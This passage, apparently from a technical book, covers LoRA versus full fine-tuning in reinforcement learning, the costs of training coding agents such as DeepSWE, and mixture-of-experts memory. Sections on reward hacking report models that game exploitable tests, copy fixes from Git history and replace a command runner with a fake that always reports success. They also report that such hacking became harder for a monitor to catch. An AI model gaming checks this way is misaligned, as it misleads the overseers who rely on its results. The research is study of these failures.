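Several of the cheap reinforcement learning runs in the last case trained only an adapter. Such runs are a good substitute for full fine-tuning only if an adapter learns as much from rewards as the whole model does. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested whether it does. In the report's mathematics runs, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

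### How the experiments worked

Schulman and his colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. They ran a separate learning-rate sweep for every condition and compared the best results, so a badly chosen rate could not make one method look worse.

The supervised runs made one pass over Ai2's Tülu 3 instruction data or part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces. The team compared losses instead of scoring generated answers, because losses are less noisy and don't depend on the choice of test.

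The reinforcement learning runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers and a simpler objective than GRPO's. For each token, training increases:

(trainer's probability / engine's probability) · A

Here A is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. In the main runs, the team trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MATH, a harder set. They avoided Qwen for these runs because its pretraining included data that improves math performance, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from reinforcement learning. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder dataset, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

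### Supervised training: equal until the adapter is full

At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning's. Lower ranks kept up at first and then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks fell behind first. More training still reduced their loss.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to a limit on how much an adapter can store. It cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so memorizing a dataset takes at most about as many bits as it has tokens. A million conversations of 500 tokens each would take up to about 500 million bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-16 adapter has 42 million parameters and could store 84 million bits, while a rank-128 adapter could store 670 million. AuditBench's synthetic documents come to about 20 million bits per behaviour, and its rank-64 adapters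 on Llama 70B could store over 80 times as much. An adapter may need less capacity than these estimates suggest, since a model can learn from a text without memorizing it.

A replication by the AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) fits this account. When trained to write clinical notes, LoRA models with ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those with rank 8 and above kept up. The answers were about 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million bits in total. For a model with Llama 8B's dimensions, the 2-bit rule would also place the limit between ranks 4 and 8, which could store 21 million and 42 million bits respectively.

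On a small dataset of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference matters mainly to teams that use large batches to keep many GPUs busy.

A rank-256 adapter on only the attention matrices, the placement the original LoRA paper recommended, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further.

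Thinking Machines Lab cites an earlier study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), for the finding that LoRA falls behind when training resembles pretraining, with more data than the adapter can store. On that reading, the two studies mostly agree, despite the earlier one's less favourable title. They also agree that adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brings no benefit and that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

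### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

On GSM8K and MATH, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning at every rank, within the noise of reinforcement learning. It also worked well over a wider range of learning rates.

On DeepMath, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical training curves and similarly close results on competition problems outside the training set. With both methods, the models wrote longer answers as training went on and began to backtrack and check their work. This shared behavior is more informative for safety research than equal accuracy, because it suggests that the LoRA adapter learned to solve problems in a similar way to full fine-tuning.

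A rank-1 adapter on Llama 8B's layers needs about 42 MB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus 16 GB for the frozen model. Full fine-tuning needs 128 GB.

### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines Lab had expected low ranks to be enough, because a reward tells the model very little. In basic policy-gradient training, the update from one rollout is:

update = S · A

S, the gradient of the log probability of the rollout, depends on the model and the rollout but not on how the program scores answers. Only the advantage A depends on the scoring, so an update can't contain more information about the scoring than A does. If A can take B different values, it provides at most log₂ B bits. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the maximum is 1 bit, however long the answer is. In supervised training, an answer of several thousand tokens can provide several thousand bits.

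The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

Thinking Machines counts 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, almost ten times that number. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, which provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the result.

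One bit per answer is an upper limit. If 10% of answers are correct, each result carries only 0.47 bits on average, and if none are correct, the model learns nothing. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) later showed the second case on very hard mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B and another 8B model, Apertus, stayed below 4% accuracy with every adapter tested, so a larger adapter does not help when the model almost never solves the task.

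The argument counts only information about the scoring. Each update also makes the wording of rewarded answers more likely, including details unrelated to their success, and these take up space in the adapter too. A rank-1 adapter can also change each matrix's output along only one direction, and a useful change might need several. The bit count makes it plausible that LoRA could match full fine-tuning at rank 1, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

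Richer rewards weaken the argument further. A grader with 16 possible scores can provide 4 bits per answer, and an agent that receives a separate right-or-wrong score for each of 50 actions can get 50 bits per session. Thinking Machines Lab itself says the one-bit claim may hold only for policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trains the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each session.

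Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, tested LoRA with a separate training signal for every token. The model first writes a few lines of advice based on a finished attempt. The same model, with that advice in its prompt, then computes the probability of each token in a new attempt, and training favours tokens that the advice makes more likely. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems:

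| Model and method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 73.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, rank 128 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rank 64 | 70.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, full fine-tuning | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, rank 128 | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, rank 64 | 78.3% | 85.1% |

On the 8B model, LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on AIME 2024. The higher rank did better in every comparison, as expected if adapter capacity limits learning. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 1.6-point gap at 8B is about half a problem. The paper also gives only one learning rate, which may have been too low for LoRA. It lists 104 million adapter parameters for rank 128 on the 8B model, while Kazakov and Javat count 348 million. The adapters may have covered only some of the matrices, which alone could explain the gap in scores.

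### Two thirds of the operations

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic in each training step, because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights. For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning needs 3N² multiply-adds per token, N² in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass. LoRA skips the N² that would go into the gradient for W. The matrices A and B have NR entries each at rank R and need the full calculation, which adds 6NR:

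LoRA / full fine-tuning = (2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N

For N = 4,096, LoRA needs 0.67 times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 0.79 times as much at rank 256. Above rank 682, it needs more. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which both methods compute.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, says that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, but a run is unlikely to be a third cheaper in practice. Zhu and colleagues' timings, described in the AuditBench case, suggest that a LoRA layer can even be slower than a fully trained one. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) found that the two methods took about the same time per step in reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B.

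Generation time limits the saving further. In the earlier example with 2,000-token answers, training took 7 of the 20 GPU-hours, so cutting training time by a third would lower the bill from $60 to about $53. With 16,000-token answers, the same cut would lower the bill by only about 5%.

### A learning rate ten times as high

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A formula fitted to sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. Preliminary evidence suggests a factor of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. Changes to LoRA's A matrix have almost no effect until its B matrix has grown from zero, and a short run spends much of its time in this slow phase.

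The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank r if the software multiplies the adapter's output by α/r. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, which all have the same expected first update. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected first update doesn't depend on r. Early in training, the learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the team worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from taking effect.

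Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can give misleading results. If that rate is the best one for full fine-tuning, LoRA will learn too slowly, and researchers will probably conclude that adapters can't learn the task. If they are measuring a harmful behaviour, they may conclude that LoRA is safer. If the rate is the best one for LoRA, full fine-tuning may become unstable and appear to destroy the model's other abilities.

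The size of LoRA's first updates depends on the learning rate, α and the initial scale of A. A paper that reports the learning rate but not α therefore leaves out a value that another team would need to reproduce the training.

The factor of ten has no good theoretical explanation. Thinking Machines tried to derive it and got a ratio equal to the model's hidden size divided by 2α, which would be 64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues derive a ratio that grows with the square root of the model's width, so it would double in a model four times as wide, but the fit to 14 models showed no such growth.

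Chen and colleagues also found a set-up in which the learning rate needs no conversion between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Standard LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If A starts at zero and B is random instead, and the multiplier stays at 1 for every rank, LoRA's best learning rate should in theory scale with model width in the same way as full fine-tuning's. The two best rates were nearly the same in most of their experiments, including GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B, so a team could search for a good rate with cheap LoRA runs and then use it for full fine-tuning. In their GRPO experiments, a poor rate lowered the final reward and could make training take two to four times as long.

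### Rank collapse on hard problems

The clearest failure of LoRA in reinforcement learning is at high ranks. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on DeepMath-Hard, the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Each batch size below counts answers, with eight per problem, and a dash means no reported run:

| Rank | Batch of 64, 674 updates | Batch of 128, 337 updates | Batch of 256, 168 updates |
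|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | – | – |
| 4 | 79.3% | – | – |
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 16 | 76.2% | – | – |
| 32 | 77.3% | – | – |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same seed and a batch of 64. A second seed gave almost the same results for LoRA ranks 64 and 256. Using 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised the rank 256 score only to 6.6%.

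Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse with the same base model, but it chose the best learning rate for each condition and kept that rate constant during the run. Kazakov and Javat used the same peak rate, 0.00001, for every rank, with a gradual rise and decay. A constant rate made training collapse in their set-up. They made a single pass over only the hardest problems, and their base model also had to learn the answer format from rewards. They acknowledge that tuning the learning rate for each rank could shift the point of collapse.

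At a batch size of 256, the high-rank runs stayed near zero throughout, so they never started learning. The learning rate is an obvious possible cause. A rank-8 run took 13.1 hours on four H100s, which costs $157, so trying five learning rates at each of ranks 128 and 256 would cost about $1,600.

The results still support using low ranks. Ranks 1 and 4 scored at least as high as every other rank and slightly higher than full fine-tuning. One pass produced about 43,000 answers, or at most 43,000 bits of information, far fewer than the rank-1 adapter's 2.7 million parameters. The successful rank-64 adapter also left most of its capacity unused. Kazakov and Javat estimated that its weight changes effectively used about 14 of 64 directions.

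The small differences among the low ranks probably mean little, because scores from full fine-tuning ranged from 64.5% to 77.7% over three seeds. At the largest batch size, the scores in the table equal the accuracy at the end of training, so they may measure accuracy on the training problems.

On new problems, LoRA scored higher in one experiment and full fine-tuning scored higher in another. After training on DeepMath-Hard, rank-16 LoRA solved 10.0% of 60 competition problems on average, while full fine-tuning solved 1.4%. If full fine-tuning used the same 0.00001 learning rate, that rate may have been too high by the tenfold rule. In the other experiment, on logic puzzles, full fine-tuning scored 19.1% and rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8%. Each comparison used only one seed.

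### Where rank 1 did fail

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found a disadvantage for LoRA and no benefit from rank 1. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on R1's outputs. Their printed averages over six mathematics tests are higher than the plain mean of the six scores they list, so the table gives both:

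| Method | Printed average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% | 38.8% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% | 40.6% |

DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately. Yin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using standard LoRA for reinforcement learning.

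The evidence for that advice is thin. The main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and the additional LoRA tests used only lower rates, so LoRA was never tested at the higher rate that Thinking Machines Lab recommends. On a 7B model, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points (55.0% against 54.8%), with no full fine-tuning run for comparison. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, DoRA scored 84.0% with one seed but averaged 74.4% over three, close to full fine-tuning's 73.2%.

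Limited storage probably doesn't explain the failure at rank 1. The rank-1 adapter has about 1.2 million parameters on this model, and if the batch size of 128 counts answers, 1,024 updates provided at most 131,000 bits, one per answer. A poor learning rate or the restriction to one direction per matrix may have caused the failure, and only a learning-rate sweep at rank 1 would show which. Until then, rank 8 or 16 is a safer default than rank 1, and the extra memory is negligible.

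Some LoRA variants perform much worse than the original. Thinking Machines Lab had left open how well PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original weight matrix, would perform. PiSSA scored 0.2% in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, where PiSSA averaged 4.6% and standard LoRA 62.4%. They attribute the collapse partly to the large singular values that PiSSA builds into the adapter, which make the first updates too big. Their own variant keeps the same directions without this scaling and averaged 65.0%.

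mlsquare's independent replication, *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both supervised and reinforcement learning when data were limited, and that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The supervised runs used Qwen3-4B. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the practitioner kalomaze likewise describes the density of the learning signal as LoRA's main bottleneck.

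### Long runs, large models and safety outcomes

The evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning comes mostly from short runs on small models. The MATH run used 320,000 answers, about a seventeenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so the prediction that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero is a large extrapolation. Small differences between the methods could also add up over thousands of updates. Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning runs used 8B models, and the largest model in the comparisons above is a 32B model that Liu and colleagues trained with token-level signals.

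These comparisons also measured success at mathematics and puzzles. A safety researcher might want to know whether the model learns to exploit a faulty reward, hides its reasoning or becomes less honest on unrelated questions. Equal mathematics scores don't guarantee equal results on these measures, since supervised training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B noticeably misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. That difference might not appear in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating supplied ones.

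A direct test could train an 8B model on problems where the checking program has a known flaw, and count how often the model exploits the flaw during training and in new tasks. With 2,000-token answers, each run would cost about $60. Comparing rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning, each at three learning rates with four seeds per rate, would take 24 runs and cost about $1,440. The learning rates for LoRA should be about ten times those for full fine-tuning, because otherwise a difference in how often the models exploit the flaw might only show that one of them had learned less.

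## Training a coding agent by reinforcement learning: DeepSWE

In the mathematics runs of the last case, the model wrote one answer and a program scored it. A coding agent works in many steps, each time running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next, so every rollout needs a computer to run the commands as well as GPUs for the model. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes one such run, with published data, code and logs. In July 2025, the Agentica project and the cloud company Together AI trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to fix bugs in real software repositories, using 64 H100s for six days. At $3 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost about $27,600, excluding any other machines.

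About 200 updates raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests, from 23% to 42.2% with one attempt per issue. Choosing the best of 16 attempts with extra verification raised the score to 59%, the highest for an open-weight agent at the time. Much smaller models have since passed both scores. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports 62.0% with one attempt for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on tasks from R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE also used. Some of that gain must come from the newer base model. DeepSWE's description of its training setup is still useful.

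### One rollout from start to finish

The training set has 4,500 tasks. Each has its own Docker image, a packaged file system containing the repository and the software it needs. The system starts a container (an isolated environment) from the image and gives the model the bug report. The model writes some reasoning, then calls one of four tools, which run a shell command, search the code, view or edit a file, or submit the work. The system adds the tool's output to the transcript, and the model takes its next turn. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of agent training at Alibaba, puts the usual number of turns for SWE-bench tasks at 30 to 50.

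When the model submits, the system runs some of the project's tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Training then compares eight rollouts of the same task, much as in GRPO, but the loss excludes tool outputs because the model didn't write them. Each session gets one reward, so a useful search in turn 3 gets the same credit as a pointless edit in turn 30.

| Stage | GPU work | Other resources |
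|---|---|---|
| Starting the container | None | Disk for images, network, CPU |
| The model's turn | Text generation | Little |
| Running a tool | None | CPU cores, RAM, disk |
| Running the tests | None | CPU cores for up to five minutes |
| Judge or simulated user, if any | Separate GPUs or a paid model | Network |
| Updating the model | Training | Network, to send out new weights |

One server is enough to fully fine-tune a 32B model, as Drake and Eberstadt did, so the other seven mainly add speed and memory for long transcripts.

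### Containers, disks and engineers

Each update used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, so 512 containers ran at once. Other experiments running in parallel brought the total into the thousands, which crashed Docker's control program. Together AI moved the containers to Kubernetes, software that spreads them over many machines. Each machine had about 200 CPU cores and more than 6 TB of fast disk, which stored the container images in advance to avoid downloading them.

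RAM can also run out. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 256 rollouts that use 4 GB each, or 1 TB in total. At that rate, DeepSWE's 512 containers would need 2 TB. The paper's system lets containers share memory they haven't changed, which cut peak use by up to 43%. Huang and colleagues tested it on browser and desktop tasks, and containers that only run code may need less memory to begin with.

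Some teams avoid Docker. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) runs 128 isolated environments per update without containers. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the environment with models that predict what a command would return and whether the final patch would pass. Simulating the environment saves CPU and disk but needs more GPUs. It is also a poor fit for research on cheating, because a real exploit depends on file-system details that the models may not reproduce.

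Engineers also have to find and remove answers left in the environments. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models recovered fixes from a repository's Git history or copied code from leftover build files, and earned reward when the tests passed. Models did the same in evaluation runs on SWE-bench Verified, so scores there can include copied fixes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a separate agent to search for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until the agent found no more. A safety researcher studying one deliberate flaw also has to remove other exploits, because the model may otherwise learn one of those instead.

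### The bill

Together AI doesn't give a price for the CPUs. The estimate below assumes two cores per container and $0.05 per core-hour with memory included. It also assumes the containers ran for all six days, which is probably too long because the cluster released idle machines. The optional rows assume a small commercial model that costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

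| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 64 for 144 hours | $27,600 |
| Containers | 1,024 cores for 144 hours | $7,400 |
| **DeepSWE's run** | 102,400 rollouts | **$35,000** |
| Optional judge | One reading of a 30,000-token transcript per rollout | $3,100 |
| Optional simulated user | Five short replies per rollout, reading 15,000 tokens each time | $7,900 |

The total comes to 34 cents per rollout. In the earlier worked example, the same number of 16,000-token answers from an 8B model cost $1,340. DeepSWE's model is only four times as large, so most of the 26-fold difference has other causes, including longer transcripts and waiting.

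Failed attempts could easily cost more than the successful run. Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of the model that had first been trained on Claude's transcripts, and none had improved after 100 updates. At the final run's $138 of GPU time per update, those four attempts would cost about $55,000.

DeepSWE used tests to score the work, so it needed no judge, and it had no simulated user. Leaving out the user saves money but may change what the model learns. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that an agent can never earn a reward by stopping to report that it is stuck if nobody is there to answer. Training then favours persistence in every situation and makes exploiting a flaw in the grader more attractive. Under DeepSWE's reward, an honest report of failure does score 0. For a study of honesty or reward hacking, a simulated user may well be worth another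 $7,900.

### Why the GPUs wait

Gao and colleagues timed the training of Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 H800s and 128 rollouts per update. A normal update took 366 seconds, of which 54% was spent generating text, 23% training and 15% starting containers. When environments failed, updates averaged 513 seconds, and starting containers took 78% of the rollout phase. The failures raised the cost of an update from $9.76 to $13.68. In production, they occurred about once every ten updates until the team stored container images closer to the machines, after which more than 99.99% of start-ups succeeded.

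The containers' ordinary overhead costs much less. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran the same 150 commands on four kinds of infrastructure for *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The fastest took 23.4 seconds per rollout and the slowest 42.5. If all 64 of DeepSWE's GPUs waited an extra 19 seconds at each of 200 updates, the delay would cost about $200. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted environments for agents, but even by their figures, the choice of service seems to matter little at this scale. They ran fixed commands on one small repository, so their test leaves out the expensive cases, such as hundreds of machines downloading images at once.

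Slow sessions are a bigger problem. In *Dockerless* (2026), rollouts took 2,308 seconds on average, while scoring added 41 to 180 seconds. The sessions that ran almost to the time limit determined how fast training ran.

Reserving GPUs for a judge model wastes money too. Gao and colleagues set aside four of their 32 GPUs for a 7B judge, which kept them busy only 7.4% of the time. The four GPUs cost $12 an hour, about $11 of which paid for idle time. Paying per call for a judge, or sharing one between experiments, avoids this.

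### What asynchronous rollouts and caching recover

The simplest improvement is to let each session proceed at its own speed. If the software handles sessions in batches, a 10-second command in one container delays the next turn of every session in the batch. Gao and colleagues added artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn and found that running sessions independently made each update 1.23 to 2.27 times as fast, with the largest gain when the delays varied most.

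Training can also overlap with the next round of rollouts, as in the asynchronous runs described earlier. On a 32B model, this made updates 1.52 times as fast. With that speedup, a fully synchronous run the size of DeepSWE's would save about $9,500 of GPU time. Allowing rollouts from even older versions of the model added little speed and slightly slowed progress toward the target score.

Prefix caching avoids a different cost. At every turn, the model needs its whole transcript as input. If each of n turns adds t tokens, then without a cache the GPUs process:

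t + 2t + … + nt = tn(n + 1)/2 tokens

If the model reprocesses the whole transcript at every turn, 50 turns of 640 tokens each require it to process 816,000 tokens for a 32,000-token transcript. Reusing the KV cache from earlier turns reduces this to the 32,000 new tokens. *TripleKV* (2026) cites measurements in which 84.6% to 99.5% of agents' input tokens were already in the cache when it had enough room. For Qwen3-32B, the KV cache for one 32,768-token transcript takes 8.6 GB, and the GPU must either hold it while a test suite runs or recompute it afterwards.

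Shortening old parts of the transcript saves memory but can reduce reuse of the cache, because the model must recompute everything after a changed token. In *EfficientAgent* (2026), methods that rewrote early parts of the transcript lowered the share of cached tokens from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%.

Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to the containers. When a session begins with commands that an earlier session ran, their system restores the saved container instead of running them again. It also runs likely next commands while the model is still reasoning, and discards the result if the guess was wrong. Together with memory sharing, these two techniques cut rollout time by 23%.

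### How limits and failures distort the reward

A broken container can teach the model something false. DeepSWE compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other seven for the same task. Suppose all eight patches are correct, but one container stalls and its tests time out. Without the fault, every advantage would be 0. With it, the advantages are:

stalled rollout: 0 − 1 = −1

each of the others: 1 − 6/7 = +0.14

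The whole training signal now comes from the fault, and it discourages a correct solution.

Time limits cause a more systematic error. DeepSWE allowed tests five minutes, while the official benchmark allows 30, so a correct patch to a project with slow tests could score 0 every time. The model would then learn nothing about that project.

Together AI excluded sessions from the loss if they reached the maximum length, the maximum number of turns or the 20-minute generation limit. This removes some false penalties and avoids rewarding an agent that fixes the bug by accident and then edits random files until time runs out. In a test on a 14B model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward, but it also removes slow, careful sessions from training. Gao and colleagues made generation up to 1.62 times as fast by starting extra rollouts and stopping the slowest, which could have the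 same disadvantage.

Cheating is often quicker than fixing the bug, so in a study of reward hacking, a tight time limit could encourage the model to cheat more than it would in normal use. Recording why each rollout scored 0 and comparing time-outs between honest and cheating sessions would show whether this had happened.

### Reward hacking in open-weight agents

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used multi-turn reinforcement learning to test whether a model trained to follow written rules keeps following them when it is later rewarded for breaking them. They first trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution that forbids gaming evaluations, using synthetic documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning with a Claude judge. They then trained it in coding environments with exploitable tests. Each run had 50 updates, with 40 tasks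 per update and eight rollouts per task, or 16,000 sessions of up to 32 tool calls each. Every stage used rank-32 LoRA.

Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on two versions of the constitution also learned to hack, at average rates of 52% and 13%. The researchers do not attribute this gap to the constitutions, because repeated runs varied widely and one average rests on only two usable runs. After ordinary coding practice with protected tests, the same two models had hack rates of 0.5% and 6.4%, so the exploitable rewards caused most of the hacking.

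Training on the constitution may even have made cheating harder to detect. When Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored the sessions without seeing the model's reasoning, it caught 86% of the original model's hacks on one benchmark, but 61% of the hacks by models trained on the constitution.

The paper doesn't report a cost. Gao and colleagues' timings for an 8B model imply 7.6 cents of GPU time per rollout, and at that rate one run would cost about $1,200. Khursheed and colleagues describe 23 such runs, including controls, which would cost roughly $28,000 in total, about the same as DeepSWE's GPU bill. The true figure may be lower because gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few billion parameters per token. A paid judge also scored 50,000 short answers in each of 12 of the runs.

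The coding environments came from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and a much larger model, Kimi K2.5. Both models learned many exploits. gpt-oss-120b even replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. Neither model showed broad misalignment when asked about its goals or tested for sabotage.

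*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found a less consistent pattern. All four models, from 7B to 120B, learned to use the exploits when the prompt described them. Some also became misaligned, with average rates of up to 14.8% across six tests when the models had also trained on documents about the exploits. Much of that came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The two studies differ in models, environments and prior training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these determines whether reward hacking leads to wider misalignment.

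### What a cheaper imitation can replace

Supervised fine-tuning of a 32B model on 2,000 transcripts of cheating, each 20,000 tokens long, would cost about $20 at 40% utilization. That is enough training to build a model with a known exploit for testing a monitor or an auditing tool. Once the transcripts exist, the training needs no containers.

Supervised training can't show whether a model would discover the exploit or come to prefer it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models fine-tuned on examples of exploits mostly became more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. The side effects of supervised training can also differ from those of reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models became broadly misaligned after supervised training that repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment, but not after learning to hack through rewards. The training data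 also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, but it is a reason not to substitute one for the other.

Single-turn tasks have a narrower use. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, models that learned to hack on tasks with tools also hacked on programming problems without them, so a short coding test can detect the behavior. But on single-turn writing tasks, the models trained on the constitution still hacked about half as often as the original model. A team using only those tasks would have concluded that the constitution gave substantial protection. Rewarding models for following the rules in single-turn conversations didn't reduce hacking in the coding environments either.

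*Countdown-Code* (2026), a small testbed for reward hacking, covers one kind of exploit on short problems and doesn't capture cheating spread over many turns. It makes sense to debug the reward and choose a learning rate on such a testbed before paying $1,200 for each multi-turn run.

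## Mixture-of-experts models: reinforcement learning on Kimi K2

Two of the models that learned to exploit coding tests, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. MoE models need a lot of memory relative to the computation they do, and they can collapse during reinforcement learning for a reason that doesn't arise in dense models. The AI company Mind Lab had to deal with both problems when it trained Kimi K2, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes LoRA reinforcement learning on 64 H800 GPUs, using countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

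In *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, a talk on Mind Lab's work, Jiang (2026) puts the minimum for full fine-tuning at 288 A100s with 80 GB each, 256 for training and 32 for generation. BestHub's *How Mind Lab Trained a Trillion‑Parameter Agentic Memory* repeats a claim that LoRA needed about 10% of the usual number of GPUs, but the 64 GPUs used for LoRA are 22% of Jiang's 288. At $3 per GPU-hour, 64 GPUs cost $192 an hour and 288 cost $864.

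The countdown run shows that the software works at this size. Its only evidence is a reward curve, with no full fine-tuning run for comparison, so it can't show that LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning on a trillion-parameter model. BestHub also reports that a 32B model trained with LoRA did much better than a 1.5B model trained with full fine-tuning for the same compute. That supports using LoRA on a larger model over full fine-tuning on a smaller one, but it is weak evidence about LoRA itself because the models differ in size.

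### Total and active parameters

An MoE model replaces the feed-forward part of most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For an input vector x, the router computes:

scores: s = xWᵣ

output: the sum of pₑfₑ(x) over the k experts with the highest scores

Here Wᵣ is the router's own small matrix, fₑ is the network of expert e, and pₑ is a weight calculated from the scores.

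Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each. Each expert has 4.7 million parameters, so the experts total 29 billion. Each token uses 8 experts per layer, which together have 1.8 billion parameters, plus about 1.5 billion parameters in the rest of the model. These roughly 3 billion are the active parameters. All 30 billion have to stay in memory because the next token may use different experts.

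The table compares this model with Kimi K2, which has 32.6 billion active parameters. Its figures are for rank-16 adapters, with the rank on each expert divided by eight for reasons explained below.

| | 30B total, 3B active | 1.04T total, 32.6B active |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 480 GB: one server of eight H100s | 16,640 GB: 32 servers |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 62 GB: one H100 | 2,100 GB: four servers |
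| LoRA, 4-bit base | 17 GB: one 24 GB card | 560 GB: one server of eight B200s |
| Training on 10 million tokens | 0.13 GPU-hours, $0.40 | 1.4 GPU-hours, $4 |

At 40% utilization, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs less than half the GPU time of a dense 7B model, and Kimi K2 needs less than half the GPU time of Llama 70B. The memory estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B agrees with the 63 GB listed for 16-bit LoRA in the documentation of Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software.

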